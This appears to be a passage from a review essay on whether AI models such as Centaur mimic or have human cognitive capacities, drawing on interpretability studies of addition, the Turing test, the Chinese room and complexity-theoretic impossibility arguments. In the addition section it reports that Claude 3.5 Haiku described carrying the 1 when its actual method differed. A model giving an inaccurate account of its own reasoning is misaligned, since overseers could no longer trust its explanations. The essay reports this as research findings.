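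Binz and colleagues ran three simulations and judged all of them successful. The first used the horizon task, in which a person makes four instructed choices between two slot machines, then gets either one free choice or six. People try the less promising machine more often when they have six free choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, which was within the three-point margin the researchers had set. The researchers also estimated that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the second simulation, which used the two-step task, Centaur's runs ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as people's did. In the third, Centaur replaced participants who had to predict another player's moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about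 artificial ones, a gap similar to that of the original participants.

Namazova and colleagues repeated the horizon task but found that Centaur did not explore more when it had six choices, and that its share of good choices rose less over those six than people's did. Its average reward could still match people's, since different sequences of choices can earn the same total. The findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues estimated a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured the proportion of better choices directly, so both may be right about what they measured. But the task was designed to detect the horizon effect, and a simulated participant that doesn't show it could mislead a researcher planning a similar study.

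The other two tests also went badly for Centaur. In one, two slot machines paid out 80% and 20% of the time, then swapped rates after 50 trials. In some of the 32 runs, Centaur stayed to the end with the machine that was better at first, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the fine-tuning adapted better, although it was worse at prediction. The result is somewhat weakened because the test compared Centaur with a simple learning model rather than with data from people. The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's fine-tuning data. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did, and a specialist model beat it at both prediction and simulation.

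The claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment is therefore false, even if some simulations succeed. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. That may be true of recent versions or particular tasks, but a researcher would need to check it for each new kind of experiment.

### The ascription fallacy

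Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur predicts well but object to what others infer from this. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance, which treats a theory of how people do something as an explanation of how the machine does it. They argue that this mistake is easy to make with Centaur because its developers trained it to match human behaviour. A close match shows that the training worked, but many different mechanisms could have produced it.

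Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur on the two-step task with five ordinary language models that had no training on Psych-101 but could look up a file describing the task and its rewards. Llama 4 Maverick did best with a score of 0.54 (lower is better), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both scored about 0.55, and the worst model scored 0.58. All five came close to Centaur's published 0.51 and beat the specialist model's 0.61. The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095), but the other four models were significantly worse than Centaur.

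This is weak evidence that ordinary models can do what Centaur does. The file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which participants didn't know before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the score for tossing a coin. The scores are also not strictly comparable, as Da Pelo and colleagues warn. Centaur's score comes directly from its probabilities, while they estimated the other models' scores by asking for each of 300 decisions 150 times and counting the answers that matched the human choice.

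Their second tool, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, does not depend on that experiment. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on structure, generality and match with human performance. Structure counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each. For the two-step task, the score for structure depends on four requirements that Da Pelo and colleagues took from research on human learning:

- updating the estimated value of each option immediately after feedback
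- working out the value of a first choice from where it is likely to lead
- remembering the first choice until the outcome arrives
- having a limited memory, of about three or four items.

They credited Centaur with only the third, which carries a sixth of the weight, so it scored 0.17 for structure. It scored 0.37 for generality, because it cannot see or move, and 0.96 for performance. The total is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96, or about 0.42. Changing the weights by up to 30% moved the total between 0.32 and 0.51.

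The number is less exact than it looks because it rests on inexact judgements. Centaur's weights stay fixed during a task, and Da Pelo and colleagues take this to mean that it does not learn from feedback in the required way. But Centaur might still learn from its prompt, as GPT-3 did, by keeping running estimates of value in its internal activity. Researchers would have to look inside the network while it performs the task to find out. The objection that Centaur lacks a memory limit is stronger, and the 256-digit result supports it. Centaur also gets full marks on the grid for its pattern of errors, because it reproduces the human mixture of model-free and model-based choices, and this counts in its favour if we follow Marr's advice to look at failures.

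### Comparing Centaur with the brain

Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict human brain activity, using brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a separate regression on part of the scans and tested it on the rest. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007 when they pooled all the layers, and no single layer showed a significant improvement.

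Orr and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than the network becoming more like the brain. Anything that performs the task has to keep track of the choices and rewards, so the brain and a network trained to predict those choices will both contain some of this information. A regression can detect it even if they process it quite differently. In Marr's terms, the result is about the task at the computational level and doesn't establish the procedure used to perform it.

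Da Pelo and colleagues asked three language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions directly. The average correlations with the human pattern were between 0.86 and 0.93, but the sizes of the predicted levels were badly wrong. The researchers had shown the models an example of a typical pattern, and copying it may explain much of the agreement. These correlations measure something different from Centaur's peak of about 0.37, so the figures can't be compared. The experiment does show that a high correlation with brain data can easily arise even when a model doesn't process information as people do. Centaur did improve on Llama, but that improvement is poor evidence that Centaur thinks as people do.

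### Prediction without a theory

Orr and colleagues object more broadly that Centaur cannot lead to a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanism. A theory rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they go unused, and ACT-R's activation equation makes that impossible. Centaur could learn such a pattern as readily as a real one if the data contained it. If its predictions had been no better than chance, nobody could say whether the fault lay in the data, the fine-tuning, the network design or some of its billions of weights. The paper's title, *Not Even Wrong*, comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too unclear to refute.

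They also question whether Centaur does the same tasks as people. In one experiment, participants saw colours on a screen and had to press a button for one colour and do nothing for the other. Centaur instead reads a sentence stating which colour appeared. Nobody has tested people on the text versions, so it is unknown whether they would behave as they did in the original experiments.

The objection about mechanism is sound, but some claims about Centaur can still be refuted. The claim that it can simulate any experiment is testable, and the card-sorting result counts against it. However, nobody has stated the theory of the mind that Centaur is meant to support, so that theory cannot be tested. Binz and colleagues partly concede this. In both versions of the paper, they call turning the model into a theory the next step for research, and the *Nature* version no longer describes Centaur as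 the "first" foundation model of human cognition.

Binz and colleagues also showed how a model without a theory might help to find one. In a consumer experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. As a formal model, this rule fitted the choices better than the three models in the original study but worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 on a measure of misfit against Centaur's 72.5.

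Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. People were evidently weighing both considerations, not just using the expert to break ties. A weighted average of the two reduced the misfit to 71.7, level with Centaur, while keeping the formula simple enough for a person to understand. The team devised the change and scored it on the same participants, so it still needs testing on new ones. But Centaur was useful here without resembling the mind, because it showed how much of the behaviour was predictable and where the existing explanation fell short.

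*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this to experiments without people. AI agents propose theories and design experiments, and Centaur supplies 25 synthetic participants for each experiment. The researchers then test the theories on ten held-out human experiments, and conclude that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. This last test is essential because it can expose a theory that fits only Centaur's peculiarities.

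## The difference between mimicking a capacity and having it

Critics often call an AI system's success mere mimicry without explaining what real success would involve, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu define the word more exactly. A system mimics a capacity when it produces the observable signs of that capacity without the mechanism that people ordinarily think it requires. Endowing a system with the capacity means giving it a mechanism that keeps working beyond the cases it copied. Determining whether a system is a mimic therefore requires examining its architecture as well as its behaviour. They don't mean the word as an insult, and they accept that a mimic may be the more useful system.

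### Five pillars of "True Intelligence"

To apply the definition to general intelligence, one needs a view of which mechanisms general intelligence requires. Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose five, which they call pillars, and define a system's level as the number it has. They rated four systems from published descriptions, without testing any of them: a frontier language model trained to reason before answering, a robotics model that combines vision, language and movement, an agent built on the cognitive architecture Soar, and LIDA, another cognitive architecture.

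| Pillar | Language model | Robotics model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion: one representation shared by several senses, at least one of them acquired through the system's own actions | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Core directives: lasting drives from which the system derives its goals | no | no | no | partly |
| Dynamic schemata: organised knowledge that the system can revise piece by piece | no | no | yes | yes |
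| Multi-expert architecture: specialised parts that influence one another | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Orchestration layer: a central process that coordinates the parts and corrects its own errors | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Level | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

The two older systems score higher, although Subasioglu and Subasioglu acknowledge that the newer models are far more capable. They conclude that capability no longer tracks architecture. A sceptic could conclude instead that the pillars have little to do with capability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also break their own scoring rule that specialised parts count only alongside embodied sensory fusion or dynamic schemata. The language model has neither, so it should score 0.

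Nobody has implemented the framework, so there is no evidence that a system with all five pillars would be generally intelligent, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu leave that question open. For trained networks, they require evidence that disabling or steering the relevant parts changes the behaviour the pillar is supposed to produce. Researchers have already done this kind of work on addition, a much simpler capacity for which it is clear what a mimic would look like.

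### A table and a procedure for addition

Suppose one program stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, while another adds digit by digit, carrying when needed, as children learn to do at school. Given 36 + 59, the first program looks up the answer, 95. The second adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The two programs give the same answer for every pair in this range, so testing them on those pairs won't reveal a difference. The first program has no stored answer for 100 + 1, but the second can work it out by adding one more column.

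The carrying program also relies on memory, because it needs the 100 sums of single digits, but it is general because it has a rule for reusing those sums in every column. Finding memorised facts inside a network therefore does not prove that the network is only mimicking addition. Inferring from perfect scores that a network carries would repeat the ascription fallacy from the debate over Centaur.

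During training, a network can move from memorising answers to computing them. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a small network trained on modular addition, in which the count starts again at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. At first the network seemed only to memorise its examples, but after a researcher left it training over a holiday, it could also solve examples it had never seen. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so a total that passes the limit comes round to the right place.

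Language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on interpretability, that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

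The part that handles "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a table, but the model uses it well beyond written sums. It was active when the model predicted times in a list of astronomical observations and the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which is the usual explanation in human writing but not the method they had found.

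Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more unified mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons represent a number by its position on several circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of 5, for example, 6 is at position 1 and 8 is at position 3, so their sum is at position 4. Position 4 could mean 4, 9, 14 or 19, and the positions on the larger circles determine which.

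To test whether the model uses these positions, Feucht and colleagues moved its internal state from one question to another. Inserting the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months often made the model answer "February". Transfers from months to plain sums gave the predicted total, or exactly 100 more, in over 60% of cases. The errors of 100 make sense because all six circles repeat within 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with dates and times.

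Carrying across many columns is harder. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, adds three ten-digit numbers. A shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, illustrates their explanation. Before any carrying, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. The tens and units together contribute 14/10 + 11/100, or 1.51, to the hundreds column. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

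Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal states vary smoothly with this carry amount, as if the model held a slightly noisy estimate of it. A small error does no harm when the amount is 1.51, but when it is 0.99, the same error can push the estimate past 1 and make the digit one too high. Schoolchildren also make carrying errors, such as forgetting a carry, but not normally because they mistake 0.99 for 1.

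Trained networks therefore fall between the table and the school procedure of carrying. They reuse small memorised pieces in many contexts, but their methods become unreliable on some sums where carrying still works. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a long-standing disagreement over whether language models compute sums with an algorithm or a "bag of heuristics", but the label matters less than the range of sums the method can handle.

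### The Turing test and Block's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Turing offered the game as a better question and didn't claim that it proved anything about thought, but people often use it in an argument like this:

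1. We credit other people with thought because of what they say and do.
2. If a careful questioner cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine has given us the same evidence.
3. The same evidence supports the same conclusion, whatever produced it.
4. We should therefore credit the machine with thought.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block challenged the claim that it doesn't matter what produced the evidence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, such as an hour. Their machine works like an addition table, looking up everything said so far and sending the stored reply. It would pass the test, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Block compared the machine's own intelligence to a toaster's. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly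 on how the system produces it.

The best reply to Block is that a machine that looks up whole conversations could never exist. If the questioner types 200 words and has ten sensible choices for each, the machine needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, so his point about the meaning of "intelligent" stands. But a real machine that passes a long and varied test must be using a more compact method, so passing is still evidence about how it works.

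The same reasoning applies to addition. There are nearly 10³⁰ ways to choose three ten-digit numbers, and Qwen3-4B has about four billion weights, so any success it has at adding them cannot come from a table of answers. This does not show which compact method the model uses or where that method fails.

### GPT-4.5 and the five-minute test

Much shorter tests provide weaker evidence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had students and online volunteers hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like a shy young person familiar with internet culture, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

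This result comfortably met Turing's prediction that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turns people's statements back into questions, fooled the judges only 23% of the time, so the judges were not just guessing throughout.

People judged GPT-4.5 to be human only 36% of the time when it had no instructions to play a character. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the instructions made it seem more human without making it more intelligent. The experiment shows that ordinary people cannot reliably recognise this model in a short, casual conversation when it plays a suitable role. It does not show how the model would do against experts with several hours to question it, and it gives little evidence about whether the model can reason or learn as well as a person.

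### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's objection applies to a test of any length. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English for responding to Chinese characters. Searle himself knows no Chinese. His argument runs as follows:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. By following the rulebook, Searle runs a program whose answers match those of a native speaker.
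3. Searle still understands no Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The systems reply, which many philosophers consider the most serious answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, is that Searle is only one component of a system. Any understanding of Chinese would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, just as nobody expects a computer's processor to understand Chinese on its own. Searle responded that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply answer that his head might then contain a second mind that does understand Chinese, and that his own ignorance would be no evidence against it.

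This answer shows that the argument isn't a proof, because Searle could fail to understand Chinese while something else in the system understands it, but the answer doesn't show that a second mind exists. Either way, the Chinese room does little to distinguish the two addition programs. If Searle is right, neither program understands numbers, yet only the one that carries can add 100 and 1. Searle asks whether symbols can mean anything to the system that handles them, and that question could remain open even if a program had a fully general procedure.

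### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also thinks that no program could go from mimicking a capacity to having it, but his reasons come from biology. He would rename the field "algorithmic mimicry". An organism builds and maintains its own body. This property, called autopoiesis, gives it the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it. Its body and its information processing are inseparable, whereas computers keep software separate from hardware. It also lives in a world full of ambiguous and poorly defined problems, while an algorithm has only its instructions, its computing environment and its data.

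Jaeger accepts that reasoning, problem solving and some learning can be formalized in ways that algorithms can handle. But he thinks general intelligence also requires a system to set its own goals, deal with ambiguity, use common sense and create new ways of representing what it knows. He considers it extremely unlikely that current kinds of AI will ever do this, even inside a robot, and expects AGI, if anyone creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

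Functionalists answer arguments of this kind by defining a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. In terms of Marr's levels, the physical medium matters only if it changes the processing. On this view, a goal is a state that steers behaviour in a certain way, wherever it came from. For example, a baby's hunger is its own even though it came from evolution and the baby didn't choose it.

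Jaeger could reply that hunger serves the baby's survival, while a program's goals serve someone else. This difference may matter for whether a program has interests, but it doesn't show that the program would plan or solve problems any worse. The disagreement over goals is therefore largely about what "general intelligence" should include, and the usual definition of AGI doesn't require a system to be alive.

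Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot create new representations is easier to check. The small network trained on modular addition developed a circular representation that nobody had given it. Jaeger would say the pattern was already hidden in the data, but the patterns a child discovers in arithmetic were also there before, so he needs a further reason to count the child's discovery and not the network's.

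Queloz and Beckmann offer a way to study such questions without first deciding whether machines can have minds. They argue that saying a model understands a subject is a claim about its internal organisation, namely that researchers who examined its internals would find mechanisms that justify trusting it on that subject. A doctor consulting a model about an unusual case needs to know whether it has such mechanisms, because it could score 95% on a medical test by understanding diseases or by using shortcuts that fail on such a case. The same model can understand one subject and not another, which Jaeger's argument doesn't allow for.

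### Performance and competence

Both good and bad results can mislead about whether a system has a capacity. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to AI a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a system does with it on a particular occasion. For example, an image classifier can respond to variations too faint for the human eye, so people and the classifier may give different answers because they received different information. Firestone argued that researchers have to allow for such constraints to compare competence fairly.

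Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers usually apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without competence, as a student can by cheating, but seldom ask whether it failed despite being competent, as a student can by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks possible causes of failure other than a lack of the capacity being tested.

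For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, and this second method often gives better results. Answering the question requires the model to judge grammar as well as be sensitive to it.

Unequal conditions can distort a comparison in the same way. In an experiment on sentences with several nested clauses, people did better than language models, but only the people received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers overlook people's slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model.

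Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which means denying a model's competence just because it doesn't use the human method. In their example, which is also addition, a network with a general procedure would be competent even if no person adds that way, but a giant table of sums would not, because it could not deal with new cases. This shows that Subasioglu and Subasioglu's definition of mimicry is ambiguous. If addition "ordinarily requires" the school method, then a pocket calculator that works in binary only mimics it. If addition requires any sufficiently general procedure, the calculator can really add, and the circles in Llama count as a real but limited form of the capacity.

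The second reading is better because it identifies the difference that matters to someone relying on the system. It also makes the question one of degree, since a procedure can work throughout one range of cases and fail outside it.

### Tests that can tell them apart

New cases help most where the possible mechanisms would give different answers. For the table, 100 + 1 would be decisive, while another thousand sums below 100 would add nothing. Researchers usually test language models on longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training improved one model's internal representation of numbers, but its accuracy still collapsed as the numbers grew longer. Such a failure needs careful interpretation, because longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

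A model can score perfectly at every length tested and still have a gap in its ability. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small language models. All ten versions scored 100% at every length in the final test. Yet each version checks only a limited number of columns ahead for a carry, so a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can make it fail. In 999,999,999 + 1, for instance, the carry from the last column has to pass through eight such columns. Only about one column in ten adds up to 9 in random sums, so random testing would rarely reveal the problem, though someone who knew the mechanism could immediately write a question that does.

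Changing a problem's surface while keeping its structure can expose a system that has learned only familiar wording. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly without a tool. One way to decide between these explanations is to do the counting for the models and see whether they still do worse on the shuffled alphabet.

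The experiments on Llama show how changing the form of a question can hide an ability. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". Feucht and colleagues transferred its internal state from questions it had got wrong into a plain sum, and the model then gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month, though someone who saw only the answers would have blamed its addition.

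Intervening in this way tests the mechanism most directly, and it also works on less clearly defined capacities. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient whose symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", a common sign of the disease. The prompt had not named preeclampsia, but when the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for it, the answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the other diagnosis represented in the model. Suppressing those features should not have changed the answer in this way if the model merely associated the words in the prompt with "visual disturbances". The researchers stress that this was a single textbook case.

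A failed intervention also doesn't prove that a mechanism is absent. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two attempts to find and alter the carry in a model's internal activity. Neither supported a simple account of how the model carries, but the information could still have been there in another form. Networks may also have spare mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann describe twenty searches of GPT-2, an early language model, for a small part that could do a given task alone. The searches found several such parts with little overlap, so disabling one might change nothing. Positive results have limits too. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the evidence from Llama as compelling but incomplete, because steering the answer required enlarging the circles to many times their natural size.

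The most convincing evidence comes from combining these tests, using the internal mechanism to predict errors that nobody would otherwise expect. If Qwen3-4B holds a noisy estimate of each carry, its mistakes should be most common where the true amount is just above or just below a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that pattern. They then compared the model's internal signal for the column's own total with its signal for the incoming carry, and used the mismatches to correct many of its wrong digits.

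## Whether learning from human behaviour can reach or pass human ability

The language models in the addition experiments learned mostly from human text, much as Centaur learned from human choices. There are two arguments that this kind of learning is limited. One is that a machine cannot reach human level by imitating people, because that would take an impossible amount of computing. The other is that it cannot pass human level this way, because a copy is at best as good as the original.

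### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that human-level ability is out of reach. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Their Ingenia Theorem states that the engineer's task is still intractable, meaning that the computing it requires grows so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no realistic computer could finish.

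They describe each situation *s* as a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that people might display in situation *s*. The engineer can sample as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as they like from a distribution *D*, and has enough memory for a program of length *K*. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* that fits in this memory and satisfies

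Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*A* must pick behaviours that a person might display, and do so more often than random choice would. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might display two of them, random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and *A* has to do only slightly better. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If *d* is 2 and situations are 1,000 bits long, a margin of one in a million is enough. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, *δ*(*n*), shrinks no faster than the same kind of limit. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose these weak requirements, because if meeting even these is intractable, building a good imitation of a person must be too.

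Their proof is a reduction: they show that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, consists of *n*-bit strings *x*, each paired with a single bit *y*, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- No program of size *k* or less predicts *y* with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

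The task is to decide which case holds. With *n* at 10,000 and *c* at ½, the margin in the second case is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so even the best program does almost no better than a coin toss. Despite the large difference between the two cases, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

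Now suppose that a fast method *M* solves AI-by-Learning. One could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations, the bits as behaviours and *k* as the memory limit, and give *M* samples to learn from.
2. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If *M* succeeds in only one run in 100, then 500 runs will include a success more than 99% of the time.
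4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

This procedure is almost certain to give the right answer. If a perfect program exists, one of the runs should find a program that beats chance, and if no program can beat chance, *M* cannot find one. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so *M* cannot exist, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

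### The gap in the proof

*M* only had to learn from human behaviour, but the reduction gives it strings and bits that may have nothing to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof uses the letter *D* both for the distribution of human behaviour and for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. If *D* can be any efficiently sampled distribution, the reduction works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every efficient program from examples, which computer scientists already knew.

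To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces AGI in it with image recognition on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning this task is intractable too, yet a neural network learned it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a trivial task.

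A problem can be intractable in general and still be easy in particular cases. For example, it is NP-hard to find true-or-false values that satisfy an arbitrary list of logical conditions, but a computer can do it quickly if each condition involves at most two values. Human behaviour is also a particular case, and it is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack. *Counting arguments and ai* makes the similar criticism that the problems people want to solve resemble one another, so a technique that works on one often works on others.

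Every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, favour patterns found in images. To prove AI-by-Learning intractable for human behaviour, one would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour well enough. There is reason to doubt that none does, because children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, helped by feedback and whatever abilities they are born with.

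Guerzhoy says van Rooij has implied one answer, that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction doesn't help much, because it still allows strings that no person would produce. A better defence could start from the view of van Rooij and colleagues that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include the results of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that examples don't reveal the rule. Guerzhoy replies that people would write down intermediate steps, which would make the rule easier to learn, and that the training data might contain the procedure as computer code. A machine that reads the instructions is no less human-like, because people don't work out a hash function from its outputs either.

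Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AI-by-Learning is tractable for human behaviour. That question is still open.

### What a sound proof would imply

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this claim to broad capacities such as language and perception, and argue that building a mind in parts would not help, because a fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole. They add that systems seem human-like only until researchers test them rigorously. Centaur's trouble with card sorting fits that description, but too little relevant training could cause the same failure.

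Even a repaired proof would not support all of this. Intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows as situations become more complex, not how much is required for situations as complex as those people face. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI or human ability, because its results mainly concern the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general solutions. The point about limiting behaviour applies here, but the restriction to deterministic solutions does not, because the reduction also covers methods that use chance and only sometimes succeed.

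A sound proof would rule out any fast method that is guaranteed to work using examples of behaviour alone. It would count against claims that such learning must produce human-like AI, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But engineers can also use other information, such as brain scans or measured success at a task. The theorem also tests for human-like behaviour, not human-level performance. An answer passes only if a person might have given it, so Stockfish would fail whenever it found a move that no human would play.

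### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, rejects the argument that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting what someone will write can require more ability than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer of the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them.

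Suppose an entry reads "8,051, 83, 97". The writer only had to choose 83 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right must factor 8,051 to predict the rest. If the primes have hundreds of digits, multiplying them is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor such large numbers, but the example shows that predicting text, which is what they are trained to do, can be harder than writing it.

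More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists can read a result off an instrument, but a model has to predict how the experiment turned out. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word, with limited computing for each word. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular mistake requires some knowledge of how the person thinks. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can correctly guess and perform a character's mistakes without being equally prone to error herself.

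Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Some reviewers of the post thought this went too far. People also face problems that nobody solves perfectly, such as predicting what they will see next, so being human isn't a task with a fixed difficulty. One reviewer added that Yudkowsky retreats in the comments to the weaker claim that human ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly.

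The weaker claim is enough to refute the argument for a ceiling at human ability, because better predictions reduce the training penalty above human level just as they do below it. But this doesn't show that training will take a model past human level. A network of limited size might reduce the penalty more by learning about style and common facts than by learning to factor numbers.

A model that could outperform people might not do so. A perfect predictor asked to continue a beginner's chess game would play like a beginner. Getting better play from the model requires using its predictions for something other than faithful imitation.

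### How a model can outplay its teachers

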